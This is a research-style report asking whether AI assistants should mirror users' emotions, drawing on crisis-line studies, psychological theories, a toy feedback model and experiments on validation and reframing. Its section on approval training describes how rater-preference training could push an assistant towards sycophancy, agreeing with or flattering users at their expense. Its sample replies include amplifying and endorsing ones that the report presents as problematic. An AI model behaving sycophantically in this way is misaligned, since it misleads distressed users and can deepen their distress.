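# Should AI Assistants Mirror a User's Emotion? Evidence from Crisis Counseling Conversations

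## What does it mean to mirror an emotion, and what can crisis lines tell us about it?

Emotional mirroring means reflecting another person's emotion in the wording, tone or intensity of a reply. People do it in ordinary conversation, and counselors practice it as a skill. AI assistants built on large language models do it too. Many distressed people now write to them, so somebody has to decide how the assistants should respond to anger or grief. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of US adults, and more than one in eight adolescents and young adults, used such systems for mental health support.

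Crisis lines are telephone, text and chat services on which a trained volunteer or professional (the counselor) answers a person in acute distress (the help-seeker). Counselors have had to decide for decades whether to mirror a help-seeker's emotion. They aim for de-escalation, which means reducing distress, agitation or suicidal urgency during the conversation or soon after it. Text lines are the closest human parallel to an AI assistant, since both sides type, neither sees the other, and the service keeps a transcript. Researchers can therefore compare what counselors wrote with how help-seekers felt afterwards, across tens of thousands of conversations. But "mirroring" covers several behaviors that may well have opposite effects, so any test of whether it helps must first separate them.

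### Four behaviors under one name

In an interview carried by Tri States Public Radio (2020), Nancy Lublin, then head of the US service Crisis Text Line, said that counselors needed to be "capable of mirroring and validating" without solving the texter's problems. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) reports that the service's training tells counselors to reframe a texter's message, not simply restate it. This is more restrained than answering a friend's fury with fury, which "mirroring" could also describe.

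Matching is mirroring in which the reply has the same emotional tone and intensity as the message. Acknowledgement, which clinicians call validation, means recognizing the feeling as real and understandable without necessarily sharing its intensity. Amplification is replying with more intensity than the message had. Endorsement is agreeing with the person's account of what happened, why it happened, or who is to blame.

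Accepting a person's feeling is easy to confuse with accepting their account of events. *Rapport Building in Written Crisis Services* (Schwab-Reese, Short and colleagues, 2024) describes a help-seeker who told a child abuse hotline that an older brother had handled a baby roughly and burned the baby with hot milk. The counselor answered, "I can see why you would be concerned for the baby's safety." This reply accepted the worry without confirming the abuse, which the counselor had no way to check.

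Intensity also needs a more exact description. Psychologists often place feelings on two axes, following a model that James Russell published in 1980. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm the person is. *Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults* gives anxiety as an example of displeasure with high arousal, and sadness as an example of displeasure with low arousal. Anger is near anxiety on both axes. A person can move along one axis without moving along the other. For example, someone who stops shouting and begins to cry quietly has lower arousal but may feel no better. Matching copies the person's position on both axes. Amplification raises arousal. Calm acknowledgement recognizes how unpleasant the feeling is in a low-arousal reply.

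### One message, five replies

Suppose a user writes to an assistant: "They gave the team lead job to Dan. I trained Dan. My manager didn't even tell me herself, I saw it in a group email. I'm so angry I could scream, and it really hurts." The message holds two feelings, a few facts and an implied charge against the manager. An assistant could answer in any of these ways:

| Behavior | Reply |
|---|---|
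| Matching | "Ugh, that's infuriating, and it really hurts. You trained him, and then you find out from a group email! No wonder you want to scream." |
| Amplification | "This is outrageous. It's a humiliation in front of everyone you work with. I'm furious just reading it, and you should be too." |
| Endorsement | "Your manager hid behind that email because she knew the decision was unfair. She doesn't value you, and that won't change." |
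| Calm acknowledgement | "It makes sense that you're angry, and hurt as well, after training Dan and then learning this from an email. What would help most right now: talking it through, or working out what to say to your manager?" |
| Ignoring the feeling | "Promotion decisions depend on many factors. Ask for written feedback, update your résumé and set a goal for the next review." |

A reply that matches the user's emotion repeats their words with the same intensity and adds no new facts. The user may feel understood, but whether matching their anger lets it subside or keeps it going is an empirical question. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposed ethical framework for humanlike AI, predicts problems from "mirroring without containment", its term for reflecting an emotion faithfully without any structure around it.

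In the amplifying reply, the assistant introduces humiliation, which the user had not mentioned, and then tells the user how angry to be. Chi and colleagues worked with a clinical psychologist to build a rubric for scoring supportive replies. They put "You should be furious" at the third of four levels of amplification and reserve the top level for a responder who sounds more upset than the person who wrote in.

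The endorsing reply is easy to overlook because its tone is level. The user reported an email, and the assistant added a motive for it and a forecast. Chi and colleagues score such claims separately from moral agreement. "That was unfair" judges an act, while "she knew it was unfair" claims knowledge of another person's mind. Endorsement here covers both. It is not always a mistake. Chi and colleagues allow that moral agreement can be appropriate when the user has suffered a plain injustice.

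In the calm acknowledgement, the assistant names both feelings, links them to what the user reported, and does not guess at the manager's reasons. The closing question lets the user choose the next step. The assistant does not try reappraisal, which means changing an emotion by changing how the person interprets the situation. Adding "she may not have known the email would go out first" would be an example of reappraisal.

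The reply that ignores the feeling contains sensible advice, which the same user might welcome the next morning, but it gives that advice without first acknowledging the feeling. *Situating Vulnerability* describes a similar problem, "premature resolution", in which a system offers comfort before it has acknowledged the user's experience, and the user feels that the system has failed to recognize it.

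These behaviors overlap more than the table suggests. In Chi and colleagues' rubric, the highest level of validation includes naming a feeling the person has not voiced, such as a deeper sense of betrayal, but using a stronger emotion word than the person did counts as mild amplification. "You sound betrayed" could therefore be insight or escalation, probably depending on whether the user recognizes the feeling, which a rater cannot know from the text alone. Endorsement and comfort are more distinct. Chi and colleagues found almost no correlation between them in nearly 9,000 replies from one model.

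Other terms describe stretches of talk longer or shorter than a single reply. Over a whole conversation, two people's emotions can become linked. In co-regulation, the linked emotions settle towards a stable level, while in co-dysregulation, each person drives the other away from it. In co-rumination, two people go over a problem repeatedly and focus on negative feelings. A user and an assistant who spent an hour on that group email would fit this description even if every reply were calm. Linguistic coordination applies to single words. It is how much more likely a speaker is to use a type of word, such as a pronoun, just after their partner has used it. Researchers can measure it easily, but two people who both use pronouns may not be in the same mood.

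### How a crisis line conversation runs

Some crisis lines use volunteers and others use employees. Crisis Text Line gives its volunteers 30 hours of training, according to Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, and *Empath* (2026) adds that mental health professionals supervise them live. The child abuse hotline that Schwab-Reese and colleagues studied employs its counselors, most of whom have master's-level qualifications.

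A person who texts Crisis Text Line gets two automated responses and usually reaches a counselor in under five minutes, according to an undated Crisis Text Line leaflet. Counseling Today's *Crisis counseling via text* (2021) explains that the service moves the people in greatest need to the front of the queue. A person who calls 988, the US national suicide and crisis line, first hears a menu and hold music. According to UNT Health Science Center's *What to Expect When You Contact 988 For Support*, a counselor then says hello, asks whether the caller is safe, listens and shares resources.

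How help-seekers are matched with counselors affects what researchers can conclude. In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) studied about 81,000 text conversations from 2013 and 2014, when counselors picked conversations from a queue. Counselors who picked easy cases would have looked skilled, so the researchers checked for this and found that more and less successful counselors took the conversation at the top of the queue equally often. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026), which uses Crisis Text Line data from 2015 to 2020, describes random assignment, which makes comparisons between counselors more reliable.

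The conversations follow a recognizable sequence. Althoff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that sorted messages by vocabulary into successive stages and allowed only forward movement. Five stages gave the clearest picture: introductions, a first account of the problem, exploration of it, problem solving and wrap-up. Vera House's *Web Chat Training Tool* lists much the same steps: building rapport, exploring, identifying a goal, discovering next steps and ending the conversation. Counselors depart from this order when suicide seems possible, asking about suicidal thoughts at once. Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found such risk assessments in 30% of conversations.

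Because of this sequence, the timing of mirroring matters as well as the amount. Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil describe how counselors must balance addressing what the texter has already said with advancing towards a calmer state. A counselor who advances too early cuts off the empathetic connection, while one who keeps returning to what the texter has said may encourage rumination. An acknowledgement that helps early in a conversation could therefore be unhelpful later.

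According to the leaflet, conversations usually last 15 to 45 minutes and end when both sides feel that the texter has reached a "cool," safe place. But many conversations end in other ways. Texters can leave without any effort, and *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) treats disengaging midway as a separate outcome.

Help-seekers are mostly anonymous, although 988 counselors ask callers for a name, age and zip code, among other details, according to WTOP's *Reach the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline by Calling 988* (2025). Crisis Text Line's counselors do not know where a texter is. Counselor and help-seeker have no continuing relationship, though help-seekers often contact a line more than once. For *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, LaForge, Teo and colleagues (2026) interviewed young adults in Oregon who had had suicidal thoughts. Of the 25 who said how many times they had used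 crisis text services, 15 had used them at least four times.

### How researchers judge a conversation

*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) sorts the outcome measures in telephone studies into three groups: standard scales used before and after the call, callers' own reports, and ratings by trained listeners. Callers' own reports are worth dividing again, because feeling better is different from approving of the counselor.

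The most direct way to measure how people feel is to ask them, and Althoff and colleagues used a text that the service sent after each conversation: "How are you feeling now? Better, same, or worse?" Only 19.2% of conversations had an answer, and people who left in anger were probably the least likely to give one. There is also no baseline for comparison. People contact a crisis line at a very bad moment, and some would feel better an hour later whatever the counselor wrote. An answer of "better" could also mean that someone feels vindicated rather than calm. The employee in the example might feel better after reading that the manager is a coward, and then write a resignation letter.

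Other surveys ask whether the conversation was helpful or the counselor caring, and these ratings tend to be high. Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil had answers for 26% of conversations, and 89% of those were favorable. In earlier data from the same service, Althoff and colleagues found that the share of people who felt better ranged from 54% to 71% across the nine most common issues. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect such a gap if some people appreciate a counselor who has not changed how they feel. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* also reports a gap within a single survey, in which 91.5% of suicidal respondents found the counselor warm and caring but 72.5% felt more able to overcome their difficulties.

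Questionnaires before and after the conversation supply the missing starting point. The helpline in *Remote crisis intervention and suicide risk management in COVID-19 frontline healthcare workers*, for example, had people rate their distress from 0 to 10 at the beginning and at the end. But this requires somebody in crisis to answer questions before getting help. Spahn and colleagues note that a request for personal information led many users of the Quebec platform to drop out. Those who leave midway have no second score. Even with both scores, researchers cannot separate the counselor's effect from the passage of time without a comparison group, and comparison groups are scarce. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) found two randomized trials among 33 studies and rated 80% of the studies at high risk of bias.

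Observers can assess people who would never fill in a survey. Silent monitors listen to live calls, or coders read transcripts, and they score how distressed or suicidal the person seems at the start and at the end. They have to infer feelings from how people express them. Althoff and colleagues attribute a late rise in texters' positive words to the convention of thanking the counselor, and a rater could mistake those thanks for relief. Some transcripts contain too little information to score. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a Dutch chat study that lacked data on change in suicidal ambivalence for 64% of its chats. When one listener scores both the counselor's empathy and the caller's mood, a good impression of the counselor may influence the mood score.

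Nearly all of this measurement happens within minutes of the last message. Anonymity makes later contact difficult, and one Canadian telephone study in the review by Hoffberg and colleagues had one-week follow-up data for only 8.7% of its original sample. A style of reply could therefore score well on all four measures if it soothed people at first but made their grievances more entrenched a week later.

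### Why the choice of outcome matters for assistants

Companies that build assistants also choose an outcome, and they train the model towards it. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it towards replies that people prefer, a step this report calls approval training. In a common version, raters read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score *r* such that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), and they adjust the assistant so that its replies earn higher scores. Ratings and thumbs-up clicks from users can serve the same purpose. Of the crisis line measures, this signal most resembles asking whether the talk was helpful, but the person answering may be a paid rater who is not distressed. Approval training does not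 take into account whether the user calmed down unless developers measure that separately. If raters like the endorsing reply about the promotion as much as the calm acknowledgement, the training does not favor acknowledgement. If they like endorsement more, it pushes the model towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests.

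## When should mirroring calm a person, and when should it make distress worse?

Developers who measured whether users calmed down would still need some idea of which replies to try. Psychologists have proposed several answers, mostly from studying relationships outside crisis counseling, such as those between parents and babies, romantic partners, school friends, and therapists and clients. Most theories imply that a listener who becomes as upset as the speaker does little to help. They differ on what the listener should do instead and how long the relief lasts.

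### Showing whose emotion it is

The most detailed explanation of why a reflected emotion might calm someone concerns infants. When a baby cries, a parent often makes a sad face in return. Gergely and Watson (1996), in *The social biofeedback theory of parental affect-mirroring*, argue that this helps because parents usually "mark" the expression by exaggerating it, so that it resembles sadness but differs from how the parent looks when truly sad. The baby can tell from the exaggeration that the parent is not upset. Because the display reliably follows the baby's own crying, the baby comes to connect it with its own state.

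Gergely and Watson compare this to biofeedback training, in which an adult watches a readout of a bodily state that is normally hard to sense, such as blood pressure, and gradually learns to influence that state. The parent's face is the baby's readout. The baby uses it through contingency detection, a sensitivity to how closely an event depends on one's own behavior.

On this account, mirroring can fail in two ways. An overwhelmed parent may show real, unmarked distress. The baby then takes the emotion to be the parent's and becomes more distressed, because it has to cope with an upset parent as well as the original problem. Or the parent may mark the display clearly but mirror the wrong emotion, which gives the baby a misleading picture of its own state.

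Applying this to adults communicating by text is a stretch. The employee who lost the team lead job already knows whose anger it is, and text lacks facial cues such as raised eyebrows. Wording can still show who has the feeling, though. "It makes sense that you're angry" attributes the anger to the user, while "I'm furious just reading it" says the writer is angry too. The matching reply, "Ugh, that's infuriating," falls between them because the user cannot tell whether the writer is infuriated or is describing how the user must feel.

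Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centered therapy, had made a similar distinction for adults decades earlier. *Empathic* restates his 1959 definition of empathy, in which the listener accurately perceives the other person's feelings and meanings "as if" the listener were that person. A listener who loses the "as if" has moved from empathy to what Rogers calls identification. The definition includes seeing the causes of a hurt as the person sees them, but the "as if" separates this from endorsing the person's view. A listener can understand that the employee blames the manager, and why, without concluding that the manager is to blame.

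Rogers disliked mirroring as a technique. A social worker had taught him early on to "reflect" clients' feelings, but the word later made him cringe because people began to describe his whole approach as repeating the client's last words. He preferred to guess what a client was feeling and check whether the guess was right. In one of his examples, a man in a group has been making vaguely negative remarks about his father. The group leader suggests that he might be angry, and the man says no. The leader then tries "dissatisfied", and the man agrees doubtfully. When the leader suggests "disappointed", the man agrees at once and says he has felt this since boyhood. Rogers, following the philosopher and psychologist Eugene Gendlin, thought the man was comparing each word with something he could feel.

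In this theory, accuracy, as the person judges it, matters more than intensity. A wrong guess does little harm if the listener offers it tentatively and accepts the correction, so "You sound betrayed" would be safer as a question. It is less clear how far a guess may go beyond what the person has expressed. Rogers allows the listener to voice meanings the person is barely aware of, but not to dig for feelings they are wholly unaware of, since that would be too threatening. In a stricter manual that Rogers quotes with approval, Gendlin and Hendricks tell listeners to add nothing of their own and to keep the person's own words for the "touchy main things."

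Rogers also cites studies in which a therapist's empathy as early as the second interview predicted how well therapy turned out. These studies are correlational and cover treatment over many sessions, so they are weak evidence that empathy would have the same effect in a half-hour chat.

### When two people's emotions are linked

Gergely and Watson, like Rogers, focus on how a listener's response comes across, while research on co-regulation follows both people's emotions over time. Under the strict definition of co-regulation, the two people's emotions must be linked and must settle, the level they swing around must suit the situation, and each person must influence the other. In co-dysregulation, the two people also influence each other, but their emotional swings grow. Partners' moods can be as strongly correlated in a worsening quarrel as when they are consoling each other, so a strong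 correlation doesn't show which pattern is occurring.

For that reason, several researchers warn against treating similarity as a benefit. *Synchrony in Psychotherapy*, a review, notes that patients and therapists often start breathing in the same rhythm as they talk, which may bring their heart rates together. But it adds that a therapist who becomes as upset as the patient does not help, and that a complementary response is more likely to bring both back to balance. *From partner synchrony to corner support*, which deals with competitive dancers and boxers, makes the same point about panic. If one dancer's alarm spreads to the other, both may stiffen, whereas a partner who stays calm gives the frightened one information that limits the escalation. Counselors who type cannot rely on shared breathing, so they have to convey calm through their words and timing.

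The theory is also hard to apply to crisis lines because it was developed for close relationships, in which each partner has reason to react to the other's moods. A stranger can also lower someone's stress, but the influence is then mostly one-way, which is called stress buffering. A crisis counselor is a stranger whose training is meant to keep them from catching the help-seeker's panic. Good counseling is therefore probably closer to stress buffering than to co-regulation in the strict sense. Co-dysregulation is easier to imagine on a chat line or with an assistant, since it only requires a responder whose tone becomes more distressed as the other person's does.

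There was also little evidence for co-regulation among adults when psychologists proposed the strict definition in 2013. Most studies had measured only whether partners' moods moved together, no single study of adults had met all the criteria, and nobody knew whether the cycles lasted seconds or days. Reed, Barnard and Butler (2015), in *Distinguishing emotional coregulation from codysregulation*, found both patterns among 39 couples who discussed their shared lifestyle choices. Emotions settled in couples where both partners had a healthy weight and swung further from balance in couples where both were overweight. The study was small and had no experimental manipulation, so it is better evidence that researchers can tell the two patterns apart in a conversation than of what causes them.

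### Comfort, reframing and the pull of going over it again

Some of the relief may have little to do with the listener's behavior, which has been the only explanation so far. Zaki and Williams (2013), in *Interpersonal Emotion Regulation*, classify the ways people manage emotions through social contact by whether they are trying to change their own emotion or someone else's, and by whether the process depends on how the other person responds. The employee may feel better because the reply is supportive, which is response-dependent. Or just putting "angry" and "hurt" into words for a reader may help, whatever the reply, which is response-independent. If most of the relief were response-independent, the choice among the five replies would matter less than it seems to.

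Zaki (2020) also divides empathy into experience sharing (feeling what the other person feels), mentalizing (working out what is on their mind) and empathic concern (caring about their welfare). Calm acknowledgement takes a good deal of mentalizing and empathic concern but rather little experience sharing.

Nils and Rimé (2012) argue in *Beyond the Myth of Venting* that talking about an upsetting experience, on its own, revives the emotion. Most people believe that talking relieves it, and people tell others about 80 to 95% of emotional events. To tell the story, a person has to recall the event and interpret it again, usually in the same way, which sets off the same emotion. Three things sustain the emotion: a goal that the event blocked, a belief about the world that it contradicted, and the original interpretation. Sympathy changes none of them. The employee wanted the job, presumably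 thought that training a colleague would count for something, and took the group email as an insult.

Nils and Rimé therefore distinguish two kinds of response. Socio-affective responses, such as empathy, validation and comfort, give relief and a sense of closeness, but the relief wears off within hours and the need to talk returns. Cognitive responses, which offer another perspective or question an interpretation, lead to recovery, meaning that the event has less emotional impact when it comes up again. Calm acknowledgement is mainly socio-affective. By this account, it would make the employee's evening easier but leave the email as painful the next morning, unless the exchange also led the employee to see the email differently. Nils and Rimé also predict that comfort will at first leave people more upset than other responses, even though they later report having benefited from it. Their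 experiment supported the theory's central claim that recovery requires cognitive work.

Even if the cognitive responses that Rimé's theory recommends work better, people want them least soon after an event, when they do most of their talking about it. According to *Psychosocial consequences of sharing emotions*, people at this stage stand by their first interpretation and do not feel ready to change it. Listeners go along with this, offering fewer words and more comfort as the story gets more intense. Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues (2019), in *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion*, add that listeners consistently assume speakers want comfort, and that cognitive responses can leave speakers feeling lonelier.

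Rogers and Rimé probably disagree less here than they seem to. The man who settled on "disappointed" came to a new understanding of his feelings about his father without anyone offering him a reframing. An accurate acknowledgement may sometimes start the cognitive work that Rimé has in mind. They disagree about how often this happens without prompting from the listener.

Repeated comfort without such work comes close to co-rumination, a term Rose (2002) introduced in *Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys*, a study of 608 pupils between third and ninth grade. Her definition includes repetition, speculation about the problem, and a focus on negative feelings. Research showing that confiding in friends makes friendships closer seemed to conflict with research showing that dwelling on problems leads to emotional difficulties. Rose brought the two together by proposing that co-rumination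 does both. *A Closer Look at Co-Rumination* includes mutual encouragement in its definition, and an assistant's reply can supply that encouragement. "What else has she done to you?" is friendly and attentive, but it prompts the employee to go over the problem again.

Talking at length about a problem is not harmful in itself. Rimé and colleagues describe a study of girls in which two forms of co-rumination had different associations with depression: brooding together went with more symptoms, and reflecting together with fewer. They also report a follow-up of women who had described a distressing episode, more than half of whom were still talking about it three and six months later. How far each woman had recovered barely predicted how much she went on talking (−.10 over the first interval, .01 over the second), which counts against the explanation that the women who kept talking had been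 through worse episodes. Earlier talking predicted later talking much better, with coefficients of .34 and then .61. Rimé and colleagues conclude that the manner of sharing kept the episode unresolved. That is plausible, but the figures would look much the same if some women were more talkative or had a friend who was always available.

### A small feedback model

The model below uses a few lines of arithmetic to illustrate how a modest difference in tone could build up over a conversation. All of its numbers are invented.

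*distress next turn = a × distress now + b × intensity of the reply*

*intensity of the reply = k × distress now*

Here *a* is the share of distress that would carry over to the next turn regardless of the reply's intensity, and *b* is how strongly that intensity feeds the person's distress. The responder controls *k*. At *k* = 1 the reply matches the message, above 1 it amplifies, and below 1 it is calmer than the message. Putting the second line into the first gives

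*distress next turn = (a + bk) × distress now*

so distress grows whenever *a* + *bk* is greater than 1 and shrinks whenever it is less. With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.4:

| Reply | *k* | Multiplier per turn | Distress after ten turns (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotional intensity | 0 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Half the intensity | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Break-even | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Full matching | 1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
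| Amplification | 1.25 | 1.2 | 6.2 |

A single matched reply raises distress by 10%, which a rater would hardly notice, but ten of them multiply it by about 2.6. This result depends entirely on the invented values. If *b* were 0.2, full matching would multiply distress by 0.9 per reply and calm the person down. The model therefore cannot show that matching is harmful, only what one would have to measure to find out.

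The model also has an obvious fault, because it makes a reply with no emotion the best one. If a reply is too flat, such as a list of tips in response to bad news, the person may feel unheard and repeat themselves more forcefully. In the model, this means a higher *a*. Suppose that a reply at *k* = 0.1 raises *a* from 0.7 to 0.95. The multiplier becomes 0.99, and after ten turns distress has fallen only to 0.90, much worse than the 0.35 from replying at half the intensity. The best reply then lies somewhere between flat and matching. Exactly where depends on how quickly people begin to feel unheard, which can't be determined from these invented numbers.

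Several of the theories can be expressed in terms of these quantities. If marking works in text, it lowers *b*, because an intense reply that is plainly about the other person's feeling adds less to it. If Rimé is right, reappraisal lowers *a*. Co-rumination needs an extra term, *c*, for the new distress added by each return to the problem. As long as *a* + *bk* stays below 1, distress then settles at *c* / (1 − *a* − *bk*) instead of falling to zero. With *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5 points per turn, it settles at 5 points. An hour of calm replies about the group email could keep the employee at that level.

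The coupled oscillator model, which Reed and colleagues used, is richer. If *x* and *y* are the distances of two partners' emotions from their usual levels, the first partner's equation is

*x″ = ηx + ζx′ + γy + δy′*

and the second partner has one of the same form. The left side is the acceleration of the emotion, that is, how fast its rate of change is itself changing. A negative *η* pulls the emotion back towards its usual level and sets the speed of the swings. A negative *ζ* makes the swings die down, and a positive one makes them grow. The last two terms carry the partner's influence. That makes eight quantities per couple, and they work together, so researchers have to plot the whole trajectory before they can say what a couple is doing.

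In the small model, by contrast, distress can only rise or fall steadily, and the responder has no mood of their own, only a rule for answering. This describes a spouse poorly, but it may be a tolerable first description of an assistant, whose tone depends largely on the text it is given. The richer model also needs far more data. One rough guideline is at least 16 to 90 observations per pair, spread over two or more full swings, and many text conversations would be too short for that.

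### Predictions that data could separate

The first disagreement is over whether an intense reply can calm a distressed person. In the feedback model with a fixed *b*, an intense reply adds to distress no matter whose feeling it seems to express. Gergely and Watson's theory suggests that an intense reply can still calm if it is clearly about the other person's feeling. Researchers could score replies in crisis transcripts for intensity and for how clearly they are about the other person, then test which score better predicts distress in that person's next message. They would have to compare replies to equally distressed messages, since upset people tend to get more intense replies. Randomly assigning reply styles would be better, and developers can do this far more easily with an assistant than a crisis line can with its counselors.

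Zaki and Williams allow that putting a feeling into words may bring relief, whatever the listener does, while Rimé expects it to stir the feeling up. A text line could test this by asking some people to describe their feelings while they wait for a counselor and asking others only to wait, then comparing the two groups' distress just before a counselor joins.

Rogers would expect accurate acknowledgement to be enough for lasting change in many cases, while Rimé would expect little recovery unless the person comes to see the event differently. Both predict that people will feel helped right after the conversation, so a survey sent minutes later cannot show which is right. Researchers would need to measure distress days later, when something reminds the person of the event.

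The theories also make different predictions about timing and repetition. If people reject new perspectives while an event is fresh, the same reframing should help less in a help-seeker's first few messages than near the end of the conversation. If co-rumination is the danger, the fifth acknowledgement of the same grievance should help less than the first, or even do harm, whereas on Rogers's view it should keep helping as long as it is accurate. Transcripts record the order of messages, so researchers can test both predictions within single conversations. They can also test the second over weeks among people who contact a line repeatedly.

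## What have experiments and voice recordings shown about shared emotion?

Nils and Rimé's theory calls for a delayed test, so they measured distress just after a conversation and again two days later, when they replayed a film to remind participants of what had upset them. Each of the 89 participants came to the laboratory with a psychology student who was a close friend, partner or sibling. The participant first watched the film alone. It lasted nine and a half minutes and showed testimony from two girls forced into prostitution as children, cruelty at livestock markets, and scenes from Nazi concentration camps. The student then came in and the two talked for five to ten minutes. Eighty-one participants returned for the second viewing.

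The researchers randomly assigned each student to be either sympathetic or detached, and either to offer a positive perspective or to give no opinion. One positive perspective, for example, was that the footage had helped to close the markets it showed. The table shows the averages for the four groups.

| Listener | Upset after talking (1–10) | Upset after second viewing (1–10) | Closeness after talking (1–7) | Benefit, rated two days later (1–7) |
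|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, new perspective | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 4.62 |
| Sympathetic only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 4.47 |
| Detached, new perspective | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 4.23 |
| Detached only | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 3.70 |

People who heard a new perspective found the film less upsetting. The difference, calculated from the averages and their spread, was about 0.5 standard deviations after the conversation and 0.6 at the second viewing. Sympathy made people feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but both effects were gone two days later.

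The people whose friends had only sympathized were the most upset at the second viewing. Those whose friends had been detached but had offered a new perspective were the least upset, yet they rated their conversations as less beneficial than the sympathy group did. With about 20 people in each group, that difference in ratings could be due to chance. Even so, judging the conversations by these ratings would have ranked the worst kind for recovery above the best.

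The experiment was less of a contest between comfort and reframing than it appears, because Nils and Rimé told every listener who offered a new perspective, including the detached ones, to insist that the viewer's emotions were "completely normal and legitimate." It therefore tested reframing only together with acknowledgement, delivered warmly or coolly. These listeners also had unusually good news to share, such as the closure of a cruel market. A friend who hears about a lost promotion seldom knows anything as cheering.

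The evidence that sympathy made people more upset is weaker. The difference after the conversation was about 0.4 standard deviations and barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant two days later. Nobody measured how upset the participants were between the film and the conversation, so sympathy may have raised their distress or slowed its fall.

Nils and Rimé also describe a 2004 experiment by Lepore and colleagues with a similar film. Participants either talked to someone who challenged their view of it, talked to someone who validated their view, talked alone, or did not talk. Only those whose listener challenged them recovered better than those who did not talk. However, in two earlier experiments, from 1993 and 2000, people who had talked about a film felt less stressed or more positive when they saw it again than people who had only watched it. Talking may sometimes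 help without any challenge, but nobody has worked out when.

### Validation, or the absence of invalidation

Other experiments compare validating feedback, which accepts a person's feelings, with invalidating feedback, which rejects them. *The power of invalidating communication* (Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues, 2016) cites several, including one by Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011). People who received validating feedback reported less negative emotion and showed lower physiological arousal than people who received invalidating feedback. Greville-Harris and colleagues point out that this comparison cannot show whether validation calmed one group or invalidation upset the other. In their own experiment, invalidating feedback predicted threat-related emotional, physiological and social responses, so the harm done by invalidation probably explains at least part of the difference.

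In a later experiment, described in Ohio State News' *The power of validation in helping people stay positive*, students spent five minutes thinking and writing about a time when they had felt intense anger, then told an experimenter about it. The incidents included thefts, unfaithful partners and trouble with roommates. Following a flexible script, the experimenter validated the anger of randomly chosen students ("Of course you'd be angry about that") and invalidated the anger of the rest. Guideposts' *I understand why you feel that way* reports that the sample was 307 undergraduates and that nearly everyone's mood fell while they recalled the incident. The validated students' mood soon returned to its starting level, while the other students' mood kept getting worse.

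These students were angry about something that had happened to them, as a user of an assistant would be, and the researchers measured their mood at several points. But mood might recover by itself once people stop recalling an incident, and no group received a neutral reply, so we can't tell how much validation added. The result is still a reason to be careful when offering reappraisal. One of the invalidating lines was "Why would that make you angry?", which a well-meaning listener might say to get someone to think again. The employee in the example might hear "she may not have known the email would go out first" in the same way if their anger hadn't been accepted first.

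### Going over it again, and working it off

Friends can return to a grievance for months, far longer than a laboratory conversation lasts. In 2007, Rose, Carlson and Waller followed up Rose's earlier work on co-rumination by tracking pupils over several months. Co-rumination predicted closer friendships in both girls and boys, but among girls it also predicted more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Because co-rumination came before the change in symptoms, this is better evidence than a single survey. However, the researchers could not assign anyone to co-ruminate, so something else about those friendships may have caused both the greater closeness and the symptoms.

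Sharing anger can help outside the laboratory. One diary study identified an episode of intense anger or sadness for each participant, then asked about sharing and emotion repeatedly over five days. Sharing anger had several benefits, some immediate and some delayed, while sharing sadness had fewer, which came later. Sharing anger may go better outside the laboratory partly because people choose whom to tell and when.

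People also believe in venting through physical activity, such as hitting a bag or going for a run. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. It reported effects as Hedges's *g*, the difference between treated and untreated people in standard deviations, with negative values meaning less anger or aggression. Activities that lower arousal, such as relaxation, meditation and slow breathing, had an average effect of −0.63 (95% confidence interval −0.82 to −0.43). Activities that raise arousal had an average effect of −0.02 (−0.13 to 0.09).

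The activities that raised arousal had no effect on anger on average, and they were not conversations, so these results don't show that a heated reply keeps an angry person angry. The effects also varied a great deal: jogging increased anger (0.71), ball sports reduced it (−0.36), and punching or kicking an object made no clear difference (−0.13).

Lowering arousal also helped less in people whom the experimenters had just provoked, the case that would matter most to a crisis counselor or an assistant. The effect was −0.22 in that group, with an interval that barely included zero, against −0.68 in people who had not been provoked. Only 18 of the effects came from provoked people, so the −0.22 is a rough estimate. Activities that combined calming with a cognitive element worked about twice as well as those that only calmed the body (−0.73 against −0.34). This fits Rimé's view that recovery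 takes cognitive work, though studies of mindfulness courses are only indirect evidence about how to reply to someone.

### Reading arousal from a voice

Asking people how they feel mid-conversation would disrupt it, so many researchers use the voice instead. The vocal folds vibrate during speech, and the rate of vibration, called the fundamental frequency and measured in hertz (cycles per second), closely tracks the pitch a listener hears. Researchers separate a recording into each speaker's turns, extract the fundamental frequency with software, and average it over a turn, a minute or a whole session. They take a rise in a speaker's average as a rise in arousal. If two speakers' averages tend to rise and fall together, the pair shows vocal synchrony.

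Pitch is a usable but imperfect measure of arousal. In *Body exposure and vocal analysis*, Opladen, Tanck and colleagues (2023) recorded 73 women for three neutral minutes and then for seven minutes while they looked at their own bodies and described their thoughts and feelings. Average pitch was higher in women who reported more arousal and less pleasant feelings, but it was not related to heart rate. How much pitch varied was not related to any of these measures. Opladen and colleagues also mention earlier work that found no difference in pitch between happiness and fear. So when two people's pitch rises together, they could both be alarmed or they could be sharing a joke.

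Researchers have linked synchrony in voices and movement to three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people like each other, whether a patient feels a bond with a therapist, and whether a distressed person recovers.

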